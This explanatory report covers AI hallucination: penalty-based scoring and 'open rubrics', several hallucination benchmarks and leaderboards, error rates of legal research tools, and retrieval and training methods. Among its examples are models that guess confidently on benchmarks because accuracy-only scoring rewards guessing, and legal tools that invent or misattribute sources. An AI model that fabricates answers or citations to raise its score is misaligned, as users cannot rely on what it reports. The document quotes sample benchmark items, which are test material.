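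The traditional remedy is to take away points for wrong answers. Let the error penalty be *L*. A guess then earns 1 point with probability *p* and loses *L* points with probability 1 − *p*, so its average score is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. That is better than the zero for abstaining when:

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0, so *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. India's JEE engineering exam also deducts marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. On a question with five options, a penalty of a quarter of a point sets the threshold at 20%, so blind guessing gains nothing on average.

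Rescoring OpenAI's SimpleQA results shows how much the penalty matters. The older model, o4-mini, guessed at almost everything, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half the questions. The scores below are points per 100 questions:

| Error penalty | Answer only if more likely to be right than | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Always "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 | 0 |
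| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −651 | −212 | 0 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 2/49, or about a twenty-fifth of a point, because its two extra right answers came with 49 extra wrong ones. It's hard to think of a business that would accept that trade. But at a penalty of 1 or more, both models score lower than a program that never answers.

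### Telling the model how it will be scored

The negative scores are a little unfair, because neither model was told that errors would lose points, so neither could adapt. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which are test questions that state the scoring rule. A question might add that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and "I don't know" earns 0. An equivalent version gives 75% credit for abstaining. If there is no penalty, the instructions are to make a best guess. Such a guess doesn't mislead anyone, since whoever set the question asked for it.

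The comparison between the two OpenAI models changed when the researchers reran it and told the models to guess. Under the usual instructions, the newer model, which they call GPT-5-mini, got 16.0% of the questions right and declined 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. So GPT-5-mini had looked less knowledgeable only because it abstained. Its abstentions were also sensible, because only about 9% of the extra answers it gave when guessing were right. Guessing added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones.

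The paper's main experiment tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple technique against hallucination. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were each given all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. With the technique, a model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one; otherwise it says "I don't know". The table shows the results when the questions didn't mention scoring. The paper gives scores with and without a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, and the difference between them is the share of wrong answers.

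| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with check | Wrong with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude, which already abstained on about a third of the questions. But it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy, the usual headline number, would reject it.

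With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. Part of the improvement came from stating the rule. With a penalty of 1 and no check, mentioning the penalty in the question raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the check raised them to 0.30 and 0.26.

Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so for that setting the researchers replaced the check with a different technique, in which the model picks the better of its two answers. This gained only one or two percentage points, and it doesn't show that the original check stopped reducing accuracy. At a penalty of 1, the original check also beat the baseline when the penalty was not stated to the models. The case for the check therefore rests mostly on penalising errors at all. Stating the penalty mainly lets a model adjust its behaviour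 and makes the test fairer.

Kalai and colleagues found that the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one. But the models still answered too often. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by answering nothing. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though it had been told to answer only when it was more than 75% confident. A company therefore can't get a 75% reliable assistant just by asking for one, though training with error penalties might do better.

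All four models are now out of date, and developers are still working on the problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, a launch page from September 2026, has a heading for factuality alongside those for coding and professional work.

### Whether better scoring would fix the problem

The mathematics leaves out much of what people mean by hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) notes that Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework, on which the newer theory builds, defines a "fact" as anything that the source of the training documents could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. The newer theory divides texts into valid ones and errors, but it takes the division as given and treats all errors alike, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. These simplifications seem acceptable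 for a theorem about why errors arise, but they make the theory a poor tool for predicting a particular product's error rate.

A bigger weakness is that the theorem covers only pretrained models, while customers buy post-trained ones. For post-trained models, Kalai and colleagues show that guessing maximises test scores, but they do not show how much of today's guessing the tests caused. *The System Hallucination Scale* also identifies human raters as a possible cause, because they prefer responses that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) identifies another in reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during reinforcement learning. If these favour long and confident answers, training will produce detailed fabrications. Changing the benchmarks would not remove either of these causes.

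OpenAI also released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined to answer half of the SimpleQA questions and scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor. So developers don't build models only to score well on leaderboards.

Another objection is that real users almost never put a number on how bad a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and give the example that inventing an acronym's meaning matters less than inventing a lift's weight limit. A model that follows the penalties stated in a test may still not work out for itself which of these questions is dangerous to get wrong.

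Businesses are better placed than individual users to supply the number. Suppose a correct citation saves a lawyer $100 of research, and a fake one always leads to the median American sanction of $3,000. The penalty is 30 times the reward, so the model should answer only if it is more than 97% likely to be right. A firm could put that threshold in the standing instructions of its research tool. But the overconfidence in the experiment suggests the firm would still have to check the citations.

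Caution is harder to sell in a chatbot for the general public. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues that declining to answer when unsure would spoil the experience of using it. SimpleQA exaggerates how often a cautious model would decline, since few people ask questions as obscure as when Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico. But the worry is reasonable, because someone who chats for fun loses little from a wrong answer and may switch to a competitor that always gives an answer. The same company could therefore have good commercial reasons to sell a cautious model to law firms and a more confident one to everyone else.

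New scoring only changes incentives if the benchmarks people watch adopt it. A developer that trains its model to abstain while its rivals guess will fall in the rankings, and separate hallucination tests don't help much if buyers look at other benchmarks first. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to add open rubrics, which state the penalty for wrong answers, to existing benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, rather than create new ones. Nobody has to agree on the right penalty, because a single model can do well under any stated penalty.

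Cost is not much of an obstacle, since the four-model experiment cost $2,778.56 in total. A developer can also start alone. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 already includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so answering improves the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold is far too low for a legal brief, but it stops a wild guess from scoring better than "I don't know".

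## How hallucination is scored, and whether buyers act on the scores

A buyer may find several very different hallucination rates for the same model, and they can all be right, because the tests set different tasks and divide the errors by different totals. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measured a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. OpenAI's launch page first gave 4.2% and, about three hours later, 2%, as Fortune (2026) found by comparing archived copies. On a test of legal work, the model averaged 0.03 serious hallucinations per task.

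### Questions answered from memory

The 51% comes from AA-Omniscience, which tests what a model can recall without documents or a search engine. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, in which models were told to answer only if confident. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partly correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and "I'm not certain" as an abstention.

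Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the partly correct ones, *i* the incorrect ones and *a* the abstentions. The three main measures are:

- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score has an error penalty of 1, so a model scores zero if it is wrong as often as it is right, or if it never answers. A model that never answered would have come fourth among the 36 models in the original study.

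The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of those it didn't get right, and people often misread it. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a news article, described it as a share of all answers, while giving Google's Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. That description can't be right, because if 54% of the answers were correct, at most 46% could have been wrong.

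In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with a net score of 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but came third with a net score of 46. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so Fable 5.1 got 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is the proportion of wrong answers among the 32% of questions it didn't get right, which is 22/32, or about 69%.

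Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%. If its accuracy was *A*, then it got 0.11 × (1 − *A*) of the questions wrong, and:

*A* − 0.11(1 − *A*) = 0.54, so *A* = 0.65/1.11 ≈ 59%

That leaves about 5% wrong and 37% on which it mostly abstained. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 therefore gave about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one (9.4/17.4, or 0.54, before rounding). The table shows what each model would score per 100 questions at different penalties.

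| Error penalty | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 56 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 |
| 30 | −592 | −78 |

At a penalty of 30, the earlier estimate for a lawyer's citations, neither model should answer from memory, because the lawyer needs 97% of the answers to be right. Excluding partly correct answers, about 93% of the answers Carbon gave were right, and about 76% of those Fable 5.1 gave.

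The model with the lowest hallucination rate is not always the best choice either. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score was outside the top three and so no higher than 46, which means its accuracy was at most about 48%. Even at that accuracy, Argon would be a better choice than Carbon only if a wrong answer did more than about four times as much harm as a right answer did good.

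A model's rate can also rise when it learns something. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 got 22 wrong and 10 neither right nor wrong, so its rate was 22/32, or 69%. If it learned the answers to 5 of those 10, it would still give 22 wrong answers, but its rate would rise to 22/27, or 81%. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong doesn't have this problem, and a buyer can calculate it by subtracting the net score from the accuracy.

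Scores have improved quickly. The best model in the original study, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's model then reached 13, mainly through greater accuracy. Carbon's 54 came on a harder test, after Artificial Analysis removed the questions that most models could answer. Google seems to have made its models abstain much more readily between the two generations. OpenAI's hallucination rate also fell, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for Astra on the older version of the test. Astra's accuracy also rose by four points, so it did not improve just by refusing more questions.

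### Summaries and cited answers

A business that supplies its own documents to a model may care less about the facts the model learned in training. Vectara, which sells search and question-answering software to businesses, runs a leaderboard for this kind of work. Each model summarises a set of documents, and a classifier called the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model checks whether each summary is consistent with its document. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail this check.

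Vectara's leaderboard tests whether a model's summary is faithful to the source text, so a model can do well on it without knowing anything about the subject. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists it with AA-Omniscience under "Factuality and Truthfulness", but only AA-Omniscience checks answers against facts about the world.

Many real questions fall between these two tests, because the model has to find its own sources and report them correctly. Search makes simple questions much easier. GPT-5-thinking scored 95.1% on SimpleQA when it could search the web, and about 3% of that test's own reference answers may be wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses questions that stay difficult with search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up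 questions. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

For law, research and medicine, a judging system takes up to five claims from each answer, looks for the cited source and reads the full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist, if the citation gets the source wrong, or if the source doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the statement that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper says the answers should not change over time.

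The scoring rule is different for coding, where an answer counts as a hallucination if it contains any invented software package, function, or option for a real function. The table shows the results for two models with and without web search.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| The same with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
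| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| The same with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

Search cut Claude's average hallucination rate from 60% to 30%, but it didn't help GPT-5.2-thinking with legal questions and slightly increased Claude's coding errors. On research questions, search reduced Claude's faulty references from 39% of claims to 7%. But in 30% of claims, the cited source still did not support what Claude had written, partly because many papers are PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results.

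Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer also reappeared in later answers. In coding, hallucinations became rarer as the conversation went on, probably because the questions narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked the models about invented artworks and papers as well as obscure real ones. The models abstained more often on the invented ones, perhaps because they had seen just enough about the real ones to attempt an answer.

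HalluHard counts a true statement with the wrong citation as a hallucination, so its rates are higher than they would be if only false statements counted. The judge is also imperfect. It agreed with two human annotators 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. This check covered only about 120 claims from ten answers. Both models in the table are now about a year old, so the comparison of results with and without search is more useful than the rates.

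In its own hallucination test, the legal AI company Harvey uses yet another total, dividing the number of sentences that contain a hallucinated claim by the number of sentences in the response. A memo with one false sentence in a hundred would have a rate of 1%, but a summary with the same error would fail on Vectara's leaderboard.

| Test | What the model works from | What the errors are divided by |
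| --- | --- | --- |
| AA-Omniscience | Memory | Questions it did not get right |
| Vectara's leaderboard | A supplied document | All summaries |
| HalluHard | Memory, or web search | Checked claims, or whole answers in coding |
| Harvey's own test | Long legal documents | All sentences |

### A law firm's standard written into a test

In May 2026 Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark, in which a model works through a file of documents and produces the memo or contract that a lawyer would. LawNext (2026) describes one task, based on a fictional $458 million takeover, in which the model has to read eight important contracts and other papers, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and write a memo for the board. The memo passes only if it meets all 57 criteria in the marking scheme.

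Artificial Analysis runs its own version, Harvey LAB-AA, on 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Version 1.1 adds a hallucination check. One material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, reduces the score for the whole task to zero. Harvey's studies of lawyers' preferences prompted the change, because hallucinations were a main factor when lawyers chose between two otherwise thorough pieces of work.

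Three models from different companies mark each task, and the score is the average share of them that find every criterion met. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* listed these results, among others, in early December 2026:

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
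| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 met more criteria than any other entry in the top 15 but came tenth, presumably because so much of its work contained a material hallucination. Final scores are low for every model, partly because a typical task has 55 criteria. If failures were independent, a model that met 96% of the criteria would meet all 55 only about 11% of the time.

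The check also changed what a model must do to rank first. In July, before the check was added, Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 14.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). Fable 5.2 now ranks thirteenth. Scores from the two versions of the benchmark are not comparable, and Fable 5.2 also meets fewer criteria than the leaders, so hallucination explains only part of its lower rank.

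This is about as close as a public test comes to a law firm's own standard, but it doesn't check for invented precedents, the error that has hurt lawyers most in court. It covers only the documents in the task, so it flags an invented contract term but ignores citations to case law and statutes. It would not have flagged the fake cases in *Mata v. Avianca*.

Another concern is that the hallucination checker, GPT-6 Sol, is an OpenAI model. Every OpenAI entry in the top 15 averaged between 0.03 and 0.09 hallucinations per task, while every other entry averaged at least 0.36. The difference may well be real. Artificial Analysis compared several checkers before choosing this one, and found little favouritism among the three models that mark the criteria. But the gap would be more convincing if a checker from another company found it too.

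The ranking also depends on who runs the test. Vals AI, which uses Harvey's tools and scoring method with some changes, ranked Gemini 4 Argon first in November, with 27%. No Gemini model was in the top 15 of Artificial Analysis's version. Vals AI warns that the two sets of results are not comparable, but a law firm choosing a model might reasonably expect them to agree more closely.

### Whether buyers act on the scores

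High closed-book hallucination rates have not stopped models from succeeding. Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led rankings of general capability in spring 2026 and had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, at 57%. Its hallucination rate was 86%, so it got about 37% of all the questions wrong. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a hallucination rate of 92%, and Harvey still offered it to customers in July. In its announcement, Harvey (2026) cited scores of 92.7% on the company's BigLaw Bench and 2.5% on the stricter Legal Agent Benchmark.

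Anthropic also released models that guessed more than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5's net score was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1's hallucination rate on the older version of the test was 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. Its net score stayed level because the extra right answers offset the extra wrong ones.

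None of this shows that buyers are indifferent to hallucination. Harvey gives models the documents they need, so a test without documents is weak evidence about its product. GPT-6 Astra had a 51% hallucination rate when answering from memory, but averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task on LAB-AA. Harvey was probably right to trust its own tests more. The rate from memory may still matter a little. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model that recognises the gaps in its knowledge is better at deciding when to search.

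Buyers may also accept errors because someone will check the work. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) argues that models can help a law firm without reaching 99.9%, as long as an experienced lawyer supervises them. Suppose a right answer saves a lawyer 15 minutes after checking, while a wrong one wastes 5 minutes. The penalty for an error is then a third of the credit for a right answer, and Fable 5.1 is more useful than Carbon, with 61 points per 100 questions to Carbon's 57. This holds only if the lawyer catches the errors, because one missed fake could outweigh all the time saved.

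The best evidence that buyers act on hallucination comes from their own tests. In May, Fortune (2026) quoted an executive whose company tests every model on more than 24 legal measures, including citation accuracy and invented quotations from cases. He said Claude always won on the measures that mattered, "particularly grounding and citation faithfulness", so the company used it for its highest-stakes work. The story covered the launch of Anthropic's legal product, a setting that favours praise. Still, he described a purchase that depended on private hallucination scores from the company's own tasks.

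Few buyers are likely to go this far, since most of the executives in Yen's survey did not measure the effect of AI on their business. Harvey's customers benefit from its testing without doing their own, and most firms that act on these scores may do so in the same way.

Usage and revenue figures can't show whether buyers act on hallucination scores, because buyers can't purchase a lower hallucination rate separately from a model's other abilities. Astra costs 2.5 times as much per word as GPT-5.6 Sol and hallucinates about half as often when answering from memory, but it is also better at coding and office work, and customers may be paying more for any of these. Anthropic told Fortune that legal staff are now the heaviest users of Cowork, its agent for office work. That shows they will use a model that sometimes hallucinates, but not whether they chose Claude for its accuracy or would pay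 more for fewer errors.

A contract that set a maximum hallucination rate would be much better evidence, especially if a vendor had lost business by exceeding it. So would sales figures for a cautious and a confident version of the same model sold at different prices. Vendors have little reason to publish either.

Developers may respond to rankings even if buyers don't. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its general Intelligence Index, which many people use to compare models. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination for 5%. If Anthropic had cut Fable 5.1's hallucination rate from 69% to Carbon's 11% without losing accuracy, the model would have gained about 3 points out of 100. That is a substantial gain, about half of the 6 points Astra gained over its predecessor on an earlier version of the index.

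## Making models answer from supplied documents

A company that wants fewer invented answers can have its model look things up instead of relying on memory, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The product searches documents for passages relevant to the user's question, adds them to the model's prompt, and tells the model to answer from them, usually with citations. This reduces errors, but documents can be wrong or out of date, and a model that follows them closely will then repeat their mistakes, sometimes even when it has the right answer in memory.

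### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a lawyer asks when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*. A model would probably remember the year of such a famous case, but for an obscure one it might produce a realistic-looking guess. A RAG product takes four steps instead:

1. In advance, the company splits its documents into passages. A program turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
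2. When the question arrives, the program turns it into numbers too, and picks out the passages that match it most closely. Some products also use ordinary keyword search.
3. The product puts the best few passages into the prompt with the question.
4. The model writes an answer and cites the passages it used, which the lawyer can open and read.

*Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues, includes examples of how answering from supplied documents goes wrong in products that lawyers were paying for.

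Sometimes the documents contain nothing relevant. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool should have reported that it found none, but it returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff was named Luther and the short text used the word "judge" nine times.

The search can also return the wrong passage when the right one exists. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a similar phrase with an unrelated meaning. When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases. The search matched the wording of the question, which a lawyer would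 have recognized as being about negligence.

The model may misread even the right passage. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, wrote that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the game *Second Life*, but the passage described what the defendant, the game's maker, had announced.

Finally, the answer may cite a real source that doesn't support it. Ask Practical Law AI gave the "undue burden" standard as the test courts apply to abortion restrictions, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. The three articles it cited all discussed that change, and one had the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title.

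The researchers estimated how often each cause contributed to a tool's hallucinations. An error can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply, for example because a later court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
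| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

On these figures, better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw needed a model that made better use of the documents it retrieved. The estimates are rough because the researchers could see which documents each tool retrieved but not exactly which text reached the model.

### How often the legal tools were wrong

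The study tested the tools on 202 questions in spring 2024. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned law that varied between courts or had changed, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before testing, so they couldn't choose ones that made the tools look bad. They graded every answer by hand, and another grader, working only from the written criteria, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48.

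An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The last column leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
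| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

Ask Practical Law AI rarely gave a full answer, which helps explain why it seems as safe as Lexis+ AI. It could search only articles written by Thomson Reuters' lawyers, so it often had no material to answer from. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so Westlaw had more chances to make a mistake.

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieved documents. But when the researchers counted only questions that got a direct response, the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4. The questions were deliberately hard, so these error rates are not the ones a lawyer would see in everyday work. They do show that RAG had not solved the problem of hallucination, although the vendors had suggested it had.

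LexisNexis had limited its "hallucination-free" promise to linked citations, and the links did lead to real legal documents. The study argues that a tool could meet this standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question. When LexisNexis released a second version, it said its promise was "not perfection" but repeated the claim about linked citations. This promise has some value because it addresses the kind of error that got the *Mata* lawyers fined, but lawyers still have to read the cases.

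Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times, then granted it after they published their first results. Its executives had also used "hallucination" in two ways, once apparently for invented cases only and once for any plausible but completely false response.

LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study came before LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, which LLRX dates to August 2025. Thomson Reuters now advertises CoCounsel to small firms with the words "cite with confidence" (Thomson Reuters' *AI legal research comparison for small law firms*). In April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?*. One brief can't establish an error rate, but it shows that CoCounsel's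 output also needs checking.

The main newer test of legal research tools is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), in which three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers answered 200 questions on American law. Accuracy made up half of each score. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four AI products scored within four points of each other and above the lawyers. Alexi announced on Business Wire that its answers were accurate 80% of the time, against 71% for the lawyers. The tools did worse on questions that spanned several jurisdictions, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*.

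The human baseline is useful because a firm deciding whether to buy a tool that errs a fifth of the time should know how often its own staff err. But the test provides no newer figures for Lexis and Westlaw. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published scores will tend to overstate how well the tools perform.

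### When the document contradicts the model's memory

Information a model learned in training may conflict with the passage in its prompt. Companies usually want the model to follow the passage, because their own records are more recent and more specific than what it learned.

There is a good statistical case for having models answer from supplied documents. Suppose a company's documents are right 98% of the time and the model's memory 80% of the time, with independent errors. The document is right and the memory wrong on 0.98 × 0.2, or 19.6%, of questions. The memory is right and the document wrong on 0.8 × 0.02, or 1.6%, and both are wrong on 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4%. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree on all of these questions, about 22% of the total, and the document is right in about 91% of those disagreements.

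In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models follow supplied passages or their own knowledge when the two conflict. They took well-known facts from the database Wikidata, had GPT-4 write a passage around each one, and then swapped in a false detail. In one example, the passages state that the English footballer Bobby Moore was American and that Željko Komšić is president of the United States, and the model has to name the head of state of Moore's country. A model that follows the passages answers Komšić, while one that relies on general knowledge answers Charles III, which the researchers call the "stubborn" response.

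When one fact in the document was altered, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 12% of the time and the true answer 57% of the time. When several facts in a chain were altered, as in the Moore example, it gave the document's answer less than 2% of the time. Larger and newer models tended to follow the document less often, perhaps because they have memorized more facts that can conflict with it.

These models are old, and the passages are odd enough that some resistance to them seems sensible. A person who read that Željko Komšić was the American president would suspect the document too. A wrong figure in a company record is harder to notice, and it may not conflict with anything the model learned in training.

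### Training a model to prefer the document

The *Context-DPO* team then trained models to follow the altered passages. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model two answers to the same prompt and makes it more likely to give the preferred one. Here, the preferred answer, *f*, followed the document, and the rejected answer, *s*, was the stubborn one. Training reduces this quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

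loss = −log σ( β log[π(*f*)/π₀(*f*)] − β log[π(*s*)/π₀(*s*)] )

π is the model's current probability of giving an answer, and π₀ is the probability before training. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a change in probability affects the loss. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, making the document's answer ten times as likely and the rejected answer a tenth as likely reduces the loss to 0.49. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, and in this dataset the rejected answer is the true one.

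The table shows how often each model gave each answer when the passage contained one altered fact:

| Model | Document's answer, before | After | True answer, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 92.3% | 25.6% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 69.7% | 44.3% | 12.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 78.6% | 40.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 74.3% | 43.3% | 11.6% |

When the document contained several altered facts, the gains were smaller for Llama 2, and all four models ended up following the document about half the time. Training on the preferred answers alone barely helped, raising Qwen2 from 24.0% to 24.8%, so the improvement seems to depend on also showing the model what to avoid.

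The training did not make the models noticeably less accurate when they had no document. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, no score fell by more than about two points. Bi and colleagues present this as reassuring, which it is for a buyer. The result also suggests that the models kept their knowledge and learned not to use it when a document disagreed, but this evidence is only indirect because TruthfulQA doesn't cover the altered facts.

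Careful wording of the prompt gets some of the same benefit without any training. One of the comparison methods presents the passage as something a person said and asks what that person thinks. That question has a true answer even when the passage is wrong, so the model no longer has to choose between the passage and its memory. This method raised Qwen2's score from 24% to 58% but did not help Llama 3.

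### Rewarding evidence as well as answers

A model trained to rely on documents also needs to detect when they don't contain the answer. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small models to do both. They used questions about scientific papers (from QASPER) and questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia (from HotpotQA). In both datasets, people had already marked the sentences that contain the evidence.

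The team ran each question through several search programs, which returned different mixtures of useful and distracting passages. They randomly split the results from each program in half. In one half, they made sure the passages with the evidence were present, and in the other they replaced those passages with distractors. The same question could therefore be answerable in one copy and unanswerable in another, so the model had to read the passages to tell which it was.

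The model then wrote several responses to each prompt. Each response had to begin either with a block quoting the evidence or with a block marking that the passages were insufficient and that the model was relying on its own knowledge. A separate block gave the answer. A simple program scored the response in stages:

| Response | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Breaks the format | 0 |
| Right format, wrong choice of opening block | 0.5 |
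| Correctly marks the evidence as missing | 1.5 |
| Correctly quotes evidence | 1.5, plus credit for the quotation and the answer |

After marking the evidence as missing, the model could still answer from memory, but that answer earned no credit. This was meant to discourage it from relying on memorised facts.

The last step compares each response with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

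Rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 2.0 and 2.4 become advantages of about −1.0, −1.0, +0.8 and +1.2. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely.

The faithfulness check behind the extra credit is fairly crude. It uses ROUGE-L, which scores how many words two texts share in the same order. If the evidence reads "set the relief valve to 8 bar" and the model writes 6 instead of 8, six of the seven words still match, so the quotation gets 86% of the credit even though the wrong pressure would make it worthless to an engineer.

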